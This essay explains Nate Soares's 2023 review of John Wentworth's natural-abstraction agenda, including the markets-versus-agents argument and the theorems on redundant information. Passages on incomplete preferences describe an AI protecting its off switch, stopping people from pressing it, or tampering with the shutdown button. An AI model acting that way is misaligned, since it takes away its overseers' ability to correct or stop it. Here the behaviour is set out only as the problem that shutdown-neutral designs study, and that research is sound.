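# Nate Soares's 2023 review of John Wentworth's alignment research

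## The review and the hope that Soares and Wentworth shared

"A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research" is an essay that Nate Soares posted on 28 March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where much work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want) first appears. The essay is a public agenda review, which is a signed critique of a whole research agenda, posted openly where the researcher and others can reply. A research agenda is a connected programme of questions, methods and intended results that someone pursues over years. Wentworth's was about natural abstractions, which are high-level summaries of part of the world, such as temperature, tree or window, that many different minds would find useful and learn. Soares had independently arrived at the same hope that lay behind the agenda, but he disputed whether Wentworth's mathematics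 had brought it any closer to being fulfilled.

### The two researchers

When Soares studied Wentworth's work in 2022, he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. He left much of the daily management to a colleague, Malo Bourgon, and spent his time on research and strategy. In 2023 MIRI made Bourgon chief executive and Soares president. Soares was still president in October 2026, when Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, introduced him as coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

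In 2022 Soares was occupied with a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise to all sorts of new domains, and that the good behaviour instilled by training won't generalise with them. In July of that year, Soares (2022) went through his colleagues' proposals as a series of imagined dialogues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, and concluded that most of them did not address this problem. Wentworth's was an exception. It aimed to identify an AI's concepts in a way that stays valid while the AI's picture of the world changes, which Soares counted as the first step in pointing an AI at anything in particular. He also thought Wentworth was wrong, at least about the last step, from knowing why some concepts are objective to being able to read an alien mind. He noted that these doubts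 were on his list of things to write up.

Wentworth was an independent researcher. In a May 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he traced his questions back to bacteria and financial markets. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information about its surroundings and acting on it, but their models are large dynamical systems in which nobody can point to a goal or a picture of the world. Trained neural networks present the same problem. He wanted mathematics that could start from the low-level system and identify whatever serves as its world model.

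In his July post, Soares imagined Wentworth admitting that he spent most of his time on a descriptive account of human values. Wentworth replied in the comments that he had never spent much time on that. He was spending most of his time on what form abstractions take inside a mind or a trained network, and which features of the outside world they match. He has kept working on abstraction. His evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, writes in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that he applied to do more research on natural abstractions and perhaps develop products that would test his hypotheses. Wentworth writes in *The Plan* (2025) that he spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, a more exact definition of natural abstraction, and in 2025 turned to looking for what should come next.

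### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has such summaries and that most capable learners, human or artificial, converge on them. A few weeks before Soares's review, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) published *Natural Abstractions*, a much longer restatement and critique of the agenda. It presents the case for the hypothesis in two steps. First, any mind is far smaller than the universe, so it has to throw away nearly all the detail, and most ways of doing that leave something useless. Second, although which summaries are good depends on what a mind needs to predict, most minds need to predict similar things, because most detail never reaches them in a form they could use. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, since noise swamps those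 effects long before they could matter to the mouse. The same goes for nearly any creature with nearly any purpose that involves the cat.

This matters for alignment because people value abstractions, such as music or the safety of their families, rather than particular arrangements of atoms. To give an AI such a goal, someone has to find the matching concept inside it. If the hypothesis is true, the AI probably has that concept, and a theory of what natural abstractions look like would help researchers recognise it. Wentworth's plan depends on this. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to read a network's internal concepts reliably, look through them for a good target, and then redirect the AI's own problem-solving machinery at that target. When Soares had thought about the topic at MIRI, he had mainly hoped to use the same theory to shape which concepts an AI learns, so that they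 would be recognisable to humans. He credited Wentworth with the idea of using it to recognise concepts an AI already has.

Neither man thought the hypothesis made alignment easy. In a 2023 version of the plan, which a reader quotes in the comments under the 2025 update, Wentworth gave roughly a 10% chance that networks would learn human-like concepts and that ordinary reward training would then be enough to align them. He did expect networks to learn such concepts.

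Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence mixed. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned some of the concepts human players use, and separately trained image networks often develop similar internal circuits. But they also cite experiments in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple algebra task.

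They also pointed out that people conflate two claims under the hypothesis's name. The "universality hypothesis" is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The "redundant information hypothesis" is a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that is repeated in many places in the world. Comparing minds could establish universality without revealing what property the shared concepts have in common. Someone could also write down a flawless theory of redundant information and later learn that minds pay attention to other things.

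The rotational speed of a gear is redundant information because you can calculate it from any small patch of the gear. You average the velocities of the patch's atoms, which cancels out the thermal jitter, and divide by the patch's distance from the axis. A patch 2 cm from the axis that moves at 10 cm per second gives 5 radians per second, and so does a patch 4 cm out that moves at 20 cm per second. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because you can't recover it from any measurement on the far side of the gear. The quantities that different observers track, such as the gear's speed or its temperature, are redundant, while no one tracks the exact thermal motion of one atom.

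Redundancy isn't enough to make something a natural abstraction, though. Temperature can also be read off any patch, so a blend like "three times the speed plus twice the temperature" is exactly as redundant as the two quantities in it, and nobody thinks in such blends. The agenda therefore also depends on the claim, which Chan, Lang and Jenner list separately, that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set. It also depends on most information *not* being redundant, since otherwise the hypothesis would rule out almost nothing. Wentworth expects this because influences in our universe are local. Information about a distant object has to pass through many noisy intermediate steps, and very little gets through.

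### Particle 57

Soares explained the hope with an example from physics in a section called "The Dream", which he thought was the part of the review most worth publishing.

If you knew the starting conditions of a box of classical ideal gas precisely enough and had enough computing power, you could predict the velocity of a given particle, say particle 57, after a long time by simulating every collision. If you fell a little short of that, the prediction would fail because the motion is chaotic. In Wentworth's telling of the same example, each collision multiplies your uncertainty about the velocities. If the factor were ten, knowledge accurate to twenty decimal places would be useless after twenty collisions. The uncertainty grows exponentially until nothing you knew about the initial state helps you make the prediction, except the quantities that collisions can't change.

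The total energy is one of these. Knowing it, and the number of particles, you know the average energy per particle, and your best remaining prediction for particle 57 is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard bell-shaped spread of velocities in a gas at equilibrium. It assigns a velocity $v$ a probability density proportional to

$$e^{-mv^2/2kT}$$

where $m$ is the particle's mass, $k$ is a constant of nature and $T$ is the temperature. The average energy per particle is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$, so the average energy fixes $T$, and $T$ fixes the entire distribution. Nothing else about the gas's history improves the forecast.

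What interested Soares was the shape of the progress a mind can make on this task. Someone who is still working out the physics gets steadily better at predicting the velocity. Then they reach Maxwell–Boltzmann, and from there on more intelligence buys nothing at all until the point of perfect simulation. There is no "double-energy" that a slightly cleverer mind would discover and use to do better. A superintelligence is therefore stuck with the same distribution as a physics student, and must have the concept of energy, or something equivalent to it, in order to write the distribution down. (Soares doubted that perfect simulation is available to anyone, given quantum mechanics.)

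Soares acknowledged that this was an argument, not a theorem. He guessed that one could prove a version of it for an ideal gas, but he had not seen a proof from this point of view. Wentworth would probably not object. *The Plan* uses the same example of a box of gas, lists particle number and volume beside energy, and concludes that energy is the right summary because of the gas itself, whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien.

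### From energy to windows

The wild hope, as Soares put it, is that ordinary human concepts resemble energy in this respect. The difficulty is that windows and trees are less well-behaved than the gas, which is one of the best-behaved physical systems.

Soares reconstructed Wentworth's approach in two steps. Over time, chaos erases every fact about the starting conditions except the conserved ones, so a first candidate definition of natural abstractions is conserved quantities. Taken literally, this definition is far too strict, because no law of physics conserves windows, let alone their width or tint.

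The other move starts from how people use statistical mechanics. They measure the energy of a gas by letting a few particles bump against a thermometer and inferring the rest, rather than by adding up the energies of all the particles. This works because the part they look at is tiny compared with the whole. Soares illustrated this with dice. If two dice add up to 5, you know that neither shows a six, which you couldn't infer from the average of 2.5 alone. But if two thousand dice add up to 5,000, the average is practically all you learn about any single die. So for the Boltzmann calculation to work, you must be able to infer the relevant average reliably from the surroundings. Strict conservation in a system at equilibrium is one way to get that, and perhaps there are others.

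The proposal is that the natural abstractions relating to an object are the properties you could infer from its surroundings, at least probabilistically, after forgetting the object itself. If you forgot everything about one window, you could look at all the other windows and make a fair guess at its height, width, tint and texture, but not at the position of a particular scratch. The gear example works the same way, with other patches of metal in place of other windows.

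Soares found this interesting but wasn't sure that it made sense. He worried that the recipe was circular, since it defines "window" by what you can deduce from other windows, so you apparently need the concept before you can start. He did not know whether this problem was fatal. The worry seems to me better founded for windows than for gears or gases. The patches of a gear are neighbouring parts of one solid object, so anyone can collect them without knowing what rotation is. Windows are scattered over a city among doors, mirrors and picture frames, and deciding which of these belong together is a large part of having the concept. Wentworth answered that he had mathematics for it, and the review's main technical complaint is about what those theorems provide.

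### How the review came about, and its verdict

Soares based the review on conversations he had with Wentworth about a year before it appeared. They had arranged to share a cross-country flight, and airline mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours, during which Soares says he would not stop asking questions. They also talked online. Soares wanted to restate each of Wentworth's claims in its simplest exact form and then say precisely what was wrong with it, but he managed this for only one, an argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents are. For the rest he had only misgivings. He eventually gave up on finishing the draft, showed it to Wentworth for comment, and published it with part of their chat logs in place of an explanation he had meant to write. He told readers that Chan, Lang and Jenner's post was better overall than his own.

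In short, Soares found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked at them closely. But he had hope for the questions Wentworth had chosen and for Wentworth's intuitions about them. He also admired Wentworth's willingness to aim at the whole alignment problem and to suspect that everybody else had missed something obvious. He was disappointed by results that seemed to him to yield little insight and by the weight Wentworth put on them, and exasperated by how Wentworth described them to others.

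Soares also doubted that the hypothesis would hold as broadly as Wentworth needed. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other things, and that which of them a mind notices would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. Better theorems about redundancy would not by themselves remove this objection to universality. A reader of the 2025 update made the same point, suggesting that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for humans but much less so for an AI built differently.

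Even so, Soares said he was "on net" enthusiastic about Wentworth's research directions. He reasoned that learning not to read too much into one's own theorems is easier than acquiring good research intuitions, and he thought Wentworth already had them. Soares's own earlier attempts at the same goal, by a different route, had not worked.

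## Are markets a better model of intelligence than agents?

The only claim of Wentworth's that Soares could pin down in his review was that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents. An agent here is a system that always picks the option with the highest score on a single scale, its utility function. Wentworth first made the argument in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?* and had publicly given it up by June 2023.

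### A committee with vetoes

People who expect capable AIs to be agents in this sense usually appeal to coherence theorems. Roughly, according to these theorems, a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. The classic example is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a system with less than it started with, even though its own preferences led it to accept each one. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original fruit and three pennies less.

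Wentworth pointed out that a system can be free of such circles and still have no utility function. For example, someone might refuse to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse the reverse trade. Their preferences are incomplete, which means they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Nobody can pump money out of this person. But no pair of scores for the two pizzas reproduces their choices, because unequal scores would make them swap one way and equal scores would make them willing to swap both ways at no cost.

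A committee of two behaves like this if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto any change. Wentworth argued that as long as the number of options is finite, a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences that don't go in circles. The pizza case needs two members, and an ordinary utility maximiser needs only one.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but what a market will buy depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, who never redistribute it on their own. So two markets with identical prices can respond differently to the same offer. Wentworth expected this pattern to be widespread because evolution and competition weed out systems that others can drain of resources, but don't usually penalise a system merely because its choices depend on its history. He thought people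 were probably committees too, and bet that an AI calculating someone's preferences from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating rather than one.

Wentworth's claim that markets have no utility function comes from economics, where it is called "nonexistence of a representative agent". The support for it may be weaker than the name suggests. A reader commented on the Alignment Forum copy of *Why Subagents?* that a search had found one paper ruling out utility functions of a restricted form, but nothing ruling them out in general. A bounty hadn't produced a proof either.

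### Peppers and mushrooms

Soares published his objection separately, as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The dialogue condenses a public debate between Wentworth and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a conversation that Wentworth and Soares had the next morning. Soares wrote all of it in his own voice and made up the numerical examples, including those on Wentworth's side. Wentworth told him that it did not misrepresent his views in any important way.

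One of these examples is meant to show how a market's response depends on who is rich. Alice and Bob own peppers ($p$) and mushrooms ($m$), and their utilities are

$$U_A = \log_{10} p + \log_{100} m, \qquad U_B = \log_{100} p + \log_{10} m$$

so Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Suppose the market price is 3 peppers per mushroom. Each of them stops trading when 3 more peppers would be worth exactly as much to them as 1 more mushroom. The slope of $\log_b x$ is $1/(x \ln b)$, so for Alice this happens when

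$$\frac{3}{p \ln 10} = \frac{1}{m \ln 100} = \frac{1}{2m \ln 10}$$

which gives $p = 6m$. The same calculation for Bob gives $p = 1.5m$. The dialogue has these ratios the wrong way round, because Soares put $\ln b$ on top of the fraction instead of underneath.

The slip spoils the example as printed. Soares has someone offer the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, first when Alice owns nearly everything and then when Bob does. In his version Alice accepts and Bob refuses. With the correct holdings both refuse, as they should, since the offer pays 2.5 peppers per mushroom when the going price is 3. An offer of 60,000 peppers restores the contrast. To check this, note that Alice gains exactly when $p^2m$ goes up, and Bob gains exactly when $pm^2$ goes up. Give each of them 20,000 mushrooms in the case where they are the rich one:

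| Offer for 10,000 mushrooms | Alice, starting with 120,000 peppers | Bob, starting with 30,000 peppers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 peppers | $p^2m$ falls to 0.73 of its old value: refuses | $pm^2$ falls to 0.46 of its old value: refuses |
| 60,000 peppers | $p^2m$ rises to 1.125 times its old value: accepts | $pm^2$ falls to 0.75 of its old value: refuses |

So Wentworth's point survives the arithmetic. The contrast does rely on unequal starting wealth, and Soares notes that Wentworth cares about cases that don't.

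Soares did not dispute the point, but replied that there was no reason to expect a group of traders to have consistent preferences over *total* peppers and mushrooms. The group's preferences would naturally be about who gets what. Peppers for Alice and peppers for Bob are different outcomes, and the "hidden state" appears only when someone adds the two amounts together.

### The two refused baskets

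Wentworth's answer was that the problem returns even if you keep track of who gets what. In the review's version, which is the simplest, an alien offers a market consisting of Alice and Bob a basket in which Alice loses \$1 and Bob gains \$3. Alice vetoes it. The alien then offers a basket in which Alice gains \$3 and Bob loses \$1, and Bob vetoes that. If they had accepted both, each would be \$2 richer. They have passed up a certain gain, meaning a trade or set of trades that is sure to leave everyone better off. No one can pump money out of Alice and Bob, but a utility maximiser that valued their money would have accepted both baskets and gained the \$4.

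Soares thought this was plainly wrong about capable traders, and gave three ways for them to get the money.

The easiest is a side payment. Bob can give Alice \$2 of his \$3, which leaves each of them \$1 better off even if the alien never comes back. If side payments are impossible, they can sign a contract to accept whichever basket arrives next, before they know whom it will favour. If the two baskets are equally likely, the contract is worth \$1 to each of them on average.

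Soares's last answer was logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its reasoning in every situation where that reasoning occurs. Two such agents will keep a deal they would have wanted to make, even if nobody wrote it down. In the dialogue, Alice and Bob know that they will get one of two offers with even odds. Either Alice gains \$1,000,000 and Bob loses \$1, or the reverse. They can't trade with each other. Soares says that if they are smart they will accept whichever offer comes, since the policy is worth \$499,999.50 to each of them in expectation. The gain is no longer certain, because one of them will lose \$1. This answer is also the easiest of the three to dispute, since the loser has to pay after learning that they lost. But Soares doesn't need it for the original baskets, where a side payment is enough.

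Wentworth objected that multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, so "do whatever gives the highest total utility" has no definite meaning for a group. Soares agreed that utility functions alone don't determine how to combine people's preferences, and said you also have to know what each person considers fair. He suggested, for instance, a deal that gives each person a utility halfway between those of their best and worst outcomes. That deal stays the same however anyone rescales their utilities.

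*Why Subagents?* had already allowed for side payments. In a parenthesis near the end, Wentworth wrote that a market's members can trade among themselves in response to an outside offer so that everyone is happy with it. Under that rule, Alice and Bob would accept the first basket. The baskets therefore refute a cruder model than the one he had published, and what remains of his position applies only to cases where the members have no good way to compensate each other.

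### What Wentworth conceded and what he kept

In the dialogue, Wentworth calls Soares's reply "something of an update". Soares also concedes that he has sometimes said "you can't pump money out of it" when he meant a larger set of conditions, and that he hasn't always distinguished the two in his own thinking.

Wentworth still held the descriptive claim that many existing systems can't be pumped for money but do pass up certain gains, and he bet that this describes most humans better than a utility function does. Even if clever traders would make side deals, the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Bacteria don't make such deals either, and people in real financial markets coordinate badly. Soares readily agreed that many existing optimisers are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he didn't see what this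 had to do with alignment. He expected any AI capable enough to end the period of acute danger to take such gains when it saw them.

A commenter on the dialogue thought that Soares had dismissed the difficulty of coordination. If a mind is a huge network in which each part deals mainly with its neighbours, a trade between distant parts has to pass through a chain of intermediaries, each of which must benefit from taking part. The commenter compared this to a villager in medieval France trying to send \$10 to a villager in China. One very important trade could be arranged this way, but not thousands of different ones at once. The commenter agreed that intelligence helps, but denied that it solves everything.

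Soares's argument shows that the parts of a system have a reason to coordinate whenever they could gain from it. The disagreement seems to be over how much of that gain they actually capture, which depends on how difficult coordination is. Neither Soares nor Wentworth estimated that difficulty for brains or for AIs.

### Wentworth's reversal

In June 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell published "Why Not Subagents?", which says of the 2019 argument that Soares "convinced me that it's wrong". It goes further than the dialogue, arguing that even when committee members can't pay each other, they have reason to sign a contract that fills in the missing preferences, and that this contract may need a random draw.

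A pizza example with made-up numbers shows why the draw helps. The committee has a mixed pizza. An offer of all pepperoni would be worth +3 to the pepperoni lover and −1 to the mushroom lover, and an offer of all mushroom would be worth the reverse. Each can veto an offer, so the committee refuses both and gains nothing. Suppose that 90% of offers are pepperoni. A contract to accept every offer would give the mushroom lover $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 3 = -0.6$ per offer on average, so they won't sign.

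Instead, the two can agree to draw lots beforehand, accepting either pizza with probability 1/5 and only mushroom otherwise. The pepperoni lover then expects $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 3 - 0.1 = 0.44$, and the mushroom lover expects $0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. Both are better off than with the vetoes. Once they have drawn, the committee has a definite answer to each offer, as a single agent would.

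The calculation assumes that the members know roughly which offers are coming and can bind themselves in advance. It also depends on uncertainty, which *Why Subagents?* had left out, calling the extension to uncertain outcomes a wide-open problem. Extending the argument from a committee to a single mind with incomplete preferences takes a further step. Wentworth thought that such a mind would precommit to whatever its imaginary committee would have agreed on, but he said in a later discussion that he had never worked through the mathematics.

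### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already disputed the link between coherence and utility functions in *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023. One commenter found the argument very weak and challenged him to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't seem dumb. Thornley has a practical reason to want such a system. An AI with no preference about *when* people shut it down would have no motive to spend resources protecting or pressing its off switch, but this neutrality is very fragile in an AI with complete preferences.

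He objected that Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes a myopic veto rule, under which an agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its current option only for something it definitely prefers. An agent with incomplete preferences could choose differently. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly spoiled version, A−, and can't rank B against either. A careless agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off although neither swap went against its preferences. The agent can avoid this by remembering that it gave up A and refusing A− from then on.

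Wentworth replied in the comments that such small examples rest on an unstated assumption that most trades will never come up. He expected the objection to matter much less in a larger world with many more chances to trade.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives a rule by which an agent compares whole plans and picks any acceptable plan that no other available plan beats. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and the proof doesn't depend on how large or complicated the set of choices is. That answers Wentworth's reply as he first put it. It also means incomplete preferences alone don't make anyone pass up sure gains. Alice and Bob lose their \$4 because each vetoes one basket at a time.

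After reading the proof, Wentworth changed his objection. He thought Petersen's agent would pick a plan at the start and from then on behave as though its preferences were complete. If the plan involved the off switch being pressed, the agent might make sure that somebody pressed it, and if not, it might stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that this confuses what the agent happened to choose with what it would have been willing to choose. A mule that can't rank hay against water will walk predictably once it sets off towards the hay, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He also pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes other conditions meant to stop the agent from interfering with the switch. They didn't settle the matter. Wentworth said he cared about whether the agent's behaviour would keep showing a gap between the switch being pressed and unpressed, and later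 said he was reasonably optimistic about finding a way to achieve this.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement was about what it means to lack a preference. When Wentworth's agent has no preference between two options, it keeps what it has. By 2025 Thornley was defining a lack of preference as choosing at random, partly because many choices have no obvious status quo to keep. He proposes to train AIs to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, by giving them less reward when they keep choosing the same length. He and his coauthors found that the method worked on simple reinforcement learning agents.

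Thornley now says that such an agent would have complete preferences in deployment and would maximise expected utility while ignoring any effect of its actions on when it gets shut down. This brings him closer to Soares than the earlier argument suggests, because the gaps in its preferences are meant to shape what the agent ignores, and it can still take available gains.

Two other recent papers dispute how much of this is necessary. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe systems must be able to handle incomplete preferences, but it proposes to solve the shutdown problem by making the value of shutting down depend on a person's instruction and ranking obedience above any amount of success at the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the problem's assumption that an AI would be indifferent to whether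 it had tried to tamper with the button. An AI that cared at all about respecting human preferences would probably care whether it had disobeyed an order.

A forum post from May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, accepts the utility function but denies that much follows from it. A utility function can cover an agent's own actions as well as the state of the world, so it can include a rule against breaking the law. It can also be narrow, as with a chess program that plays at a superhuman level but considers only legal moves and never tries to hack its way out of the game. If that is right, Soares could win the argument about Alice and Bob without showing much about how dangerous a capable AI would be. The post concedes that its argument is less reassuring as AIs approach superintelligence, which is the case Soares had in mind.

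## What Wentworth's theorems on abstraction prove

Soares had a short refutation of the claim about markets, but he never found one as short for Wentworth's theorems on abstraction. He concentrated on two of the theorems and did not seriously doubt that either was true. He complained that they didn't explain how a concept like "window" could resemble energy.

### Resampling and the telephone theorem

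Wentworth's post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses resampling to define exactly what it means for information to be "repeated in many places". Resampling means redrawing one variable at random given the current values of all the others. For example, if you throw away one genome from a large set of human genomes and draw a replacement based on the rest, the replacement will match the others wherever everyone's DNA agrees. Where 10% of people carry a mutation, the replacement has it with a probability of about 10%, so you can no longer tell whether the original person carried it. If you keep doing this to genomes picked at random, whatever you can still tell about the original set must have been stored in more than one place.

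Call the variables $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and let $F(X)$ be everything about them that survives such redraws. Soares examined the following theorem. For any infinite sequence of distinct variables $X_{\sigma_1}, X_{\sigma_2}, \dots$ and any fact $f(X)$ with a finite amount of uncertainty,

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(f(X);\,(X_{\sigma_k}, X_{\sigma_{k+1}}, \dots)\,\big|\,F(X)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

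MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". So if you know $F$ and go far enough along the sequence, the remaining variables contain no more information about $f$. In a gear, $F$ would be the speed of rotation. Once you know that, knowing how one patch of metal rattles doesn't help you predict how patches far away rattle.

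Wentworth's earlier telephone theorem is about information passing along a chain, as in the game where children whisper a message down a line. In the long run, the chain either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely, and it conserves only quantities that you could calculate exactly from each link alone. The theorem gives a different summary for each way of defining "far away". Resampling improves on this by giving one summary that works for every definition.

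### Finitely many windows

Soares first tried a sequence that repeats a single variable forever. The variable carries information about itself however far along the sequence you go, so the mutual information doesn't fall to zero. Wentworth answered that the variables have to be distinct, so the theorem needs infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information differs from the limit of its values in ever larger finite versions. Wentworth agreed that this happens. Soares asked what he could learn about windows from such a theorem, since there are only finitely many windows.

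He left both counterexamples as an exercise for the reader. A coin can serve as the second, though he used a different example. Suppose someone picks the coin's chance of landing heads, $p$, uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses the coin infinitely many times. You can work out $p$ from the long-run frequency of heads. Redrawing even a million tosses doesn't change that frequency, so $p$ survives resampling. Given $p$, the tosses are independent, so the first toss and all the others share 0 bits of information, as the theorem requires.

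With any finite number of tosses, enough redraws can turn any sequence of heads and tails into any other. Nothing about the original sequence survives for certain, so $F$ is empty, and the first toss shares with the others whatever it shared at the start. Two tosses match two-thirds of the time, which amounts to 0.08 bits. As you add tosses, the others come closer to revealing $p$, and the shared information tends to

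$$1 - \int_0^1 h(p)\,dp = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about one toss for someone who knows the bias.

| Number of tosses | What survives resampling | Bits the first toss and the rest still share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | 0.08 |
| 11 | nothing | 0.22 |
| 101 | nothing | 0.27 |
| infinitely many | the bias | 0 |

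Larger finite cases move further from the infinite one. Wentworth's theorem works at infinity but breaks down in finite cases, and Soares called this problem fatal because he already knew how to recognise energy in an ideal gas and wanted to learn how far one could relax the requirements. He did not object to equations that work well in finite cases and break down at infinity, which physicists often use. He thought it plausible that someone could repair the theorem.

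Wentworth's post acknowledges that in theory a finite system conserves nothing if every combination of values is possible. It also gives an example that suggests a fix. Someone measures a stick $n$ times, with a typical error of $\sigma$, then repeatedly redraws the length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. Each redraw shifts the estimate by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in a random direction, so after $T$ redraws it has drifted by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{T/n}$. If the error is 1 cm and there are 10,000 measurements, the drift is about 1 mm after 100 redraws and 10 cm after a million. Wentworth wrote that, for practical purposes, we should look for information that lasts a long time. That makes sense for a finite number of windows, but the theorem contains neither $T$ nor an error term.

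### The missing summary

Soares also couldn't see how the theorem, even if repaired, would lead back to the original hope. Wentworth told him that his question was about the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which concerns sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin flips is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias.

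The classical version deals with independent observations that all depend on an unknown $\Theta$. Suppose that a summary $G$ of fixed size is sufficient no matter how many observations you collect. Then, given some technical conditions, each observation $x$ must follow a distribution of the form

$$P(x \mid \Theta) \propto b(x)\, e^{u(\Theta)\cdot g(x)}$$

and $G$ is simply the total of $g(x)$ over the observations. Statisticians call such distributions exponential families. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution for the velocity of a gas particle is one, with the particle's energy as $g$ and $-1/kT$ as $u$. Wentworth's generalisation allows the observations to influence each other, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others, and it tolerates a limited number of exceptions.

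Wentworth wanted the theorem because abstractions are hard even to write down. A full table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on the patches in another part would grow exponentially with the number of patches, while an exponential family is far more compact.

In their chat log, $\Theta$ is whatever information makes distant parts of the world independent of each other, and $G$ summarises what your own observations reveal about $\Theta$. Wentworth thought it was enough for $\Theta$ to be small. Soares replied that the result depends mostly on the existence of $G$. He wanted to know why the world so often allows small, easily computed summaries, and a theorem that assumes such a summary exists comes close to assuming its conclusion.

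Two standard distributions show that he was right to separate $\Theta$ from $G$. Let $\Theta$ be a single number, the centre of a normal distribution with a known spread. The observations −1 and 1 then tell you exactly as much about $\Theta$ as −3 and 3 do, because only their sum matters. Now suppose that the observations come from a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails and a density proportional to $1/(1+(x-\Theta)^2)$. The likelihood of a given centre is now proportional to one divided by

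$$\Theta^4 + 4 \quad \text{for } -1 \text{ and } 1, \qquad \Theta^4 - 16\Theta^2 + 100 \quad \text{for } -3 \text{ and } 3$$

The first expression is smallest at $\Theta = 0$, so the most likely centre is halfway between the observations. The second is smallest at about $-2.8$ and $2.8$, so the most likely centre is close to one observation or the other. You can't tell which case you are in from knowing that the sum is zero. The same thing happens with more data, since you can recover every observation from the exact likelihood, and no continuous summary shorter than the full sorted list is sufficient, even though $\Theta$ is a single number.

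Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he kept forgetting to distinguish the two quantities. The gap is probably narrower in practice than the Cauchy case makes it look. With thousands of independent observations, one well-chosen estimate of the centre keeps nearly all the information the data contain about it. But that estimate is only an approximate summary, and the theorem requires an exact one.

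### What Chan, Lang and Jenner found

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner went through the mathematics more systematically. They wrote out formal proofs of the telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though they still had to clarify a few technical conditions on the second. They could only sketch the argument connecting resampling to the telephone theorem, and weren't sure it was provable.

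They also shared Soares's worry about infinity. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out its effects long before they could reach another galaxy. Taken literally, a theorem about infinite distance would exclude the gear's speed and nearly every other everyday concept. At ordinary distances, other questions arise, such as whether abstractions come in separate levels or blend gradually into each other.

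The definitions also depend on how you divide the world into variables, a problem Soares had not raised. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. You can infer the sign of each position from the other, so the sign is redundant. But you could also describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the gap between them, and physicists use both descriptions. If the gap has the same probability distribution for every midpoint, these two numbers share no information, and the redundancy disappears.

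Wentworth answered in the comments that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. An evolving creature's senses, for example, don't combine information from five distant places. One of his critics replied that it seemed perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although that description mixes all the particles together.

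The theorems also don't show that the surviving information is small compared with the system, and this smallness is a large part of what makes something an abstraction. Wentworth agreed. He had relied on an intuition from physics that there are few conserved quantities, but now thought this was arguably not true in general.

The most serious problem was in the link between the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem and abstraction. To apply the theorem, Wentworth needed a system of sparsely connected parts to stay sparsely connected once you know its redundant information. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of this was wrong, and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. Even if someone had explained why $G$ exists, Wentworth would still have had no proof that the theorem applied to abstractions.

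### Natural latents

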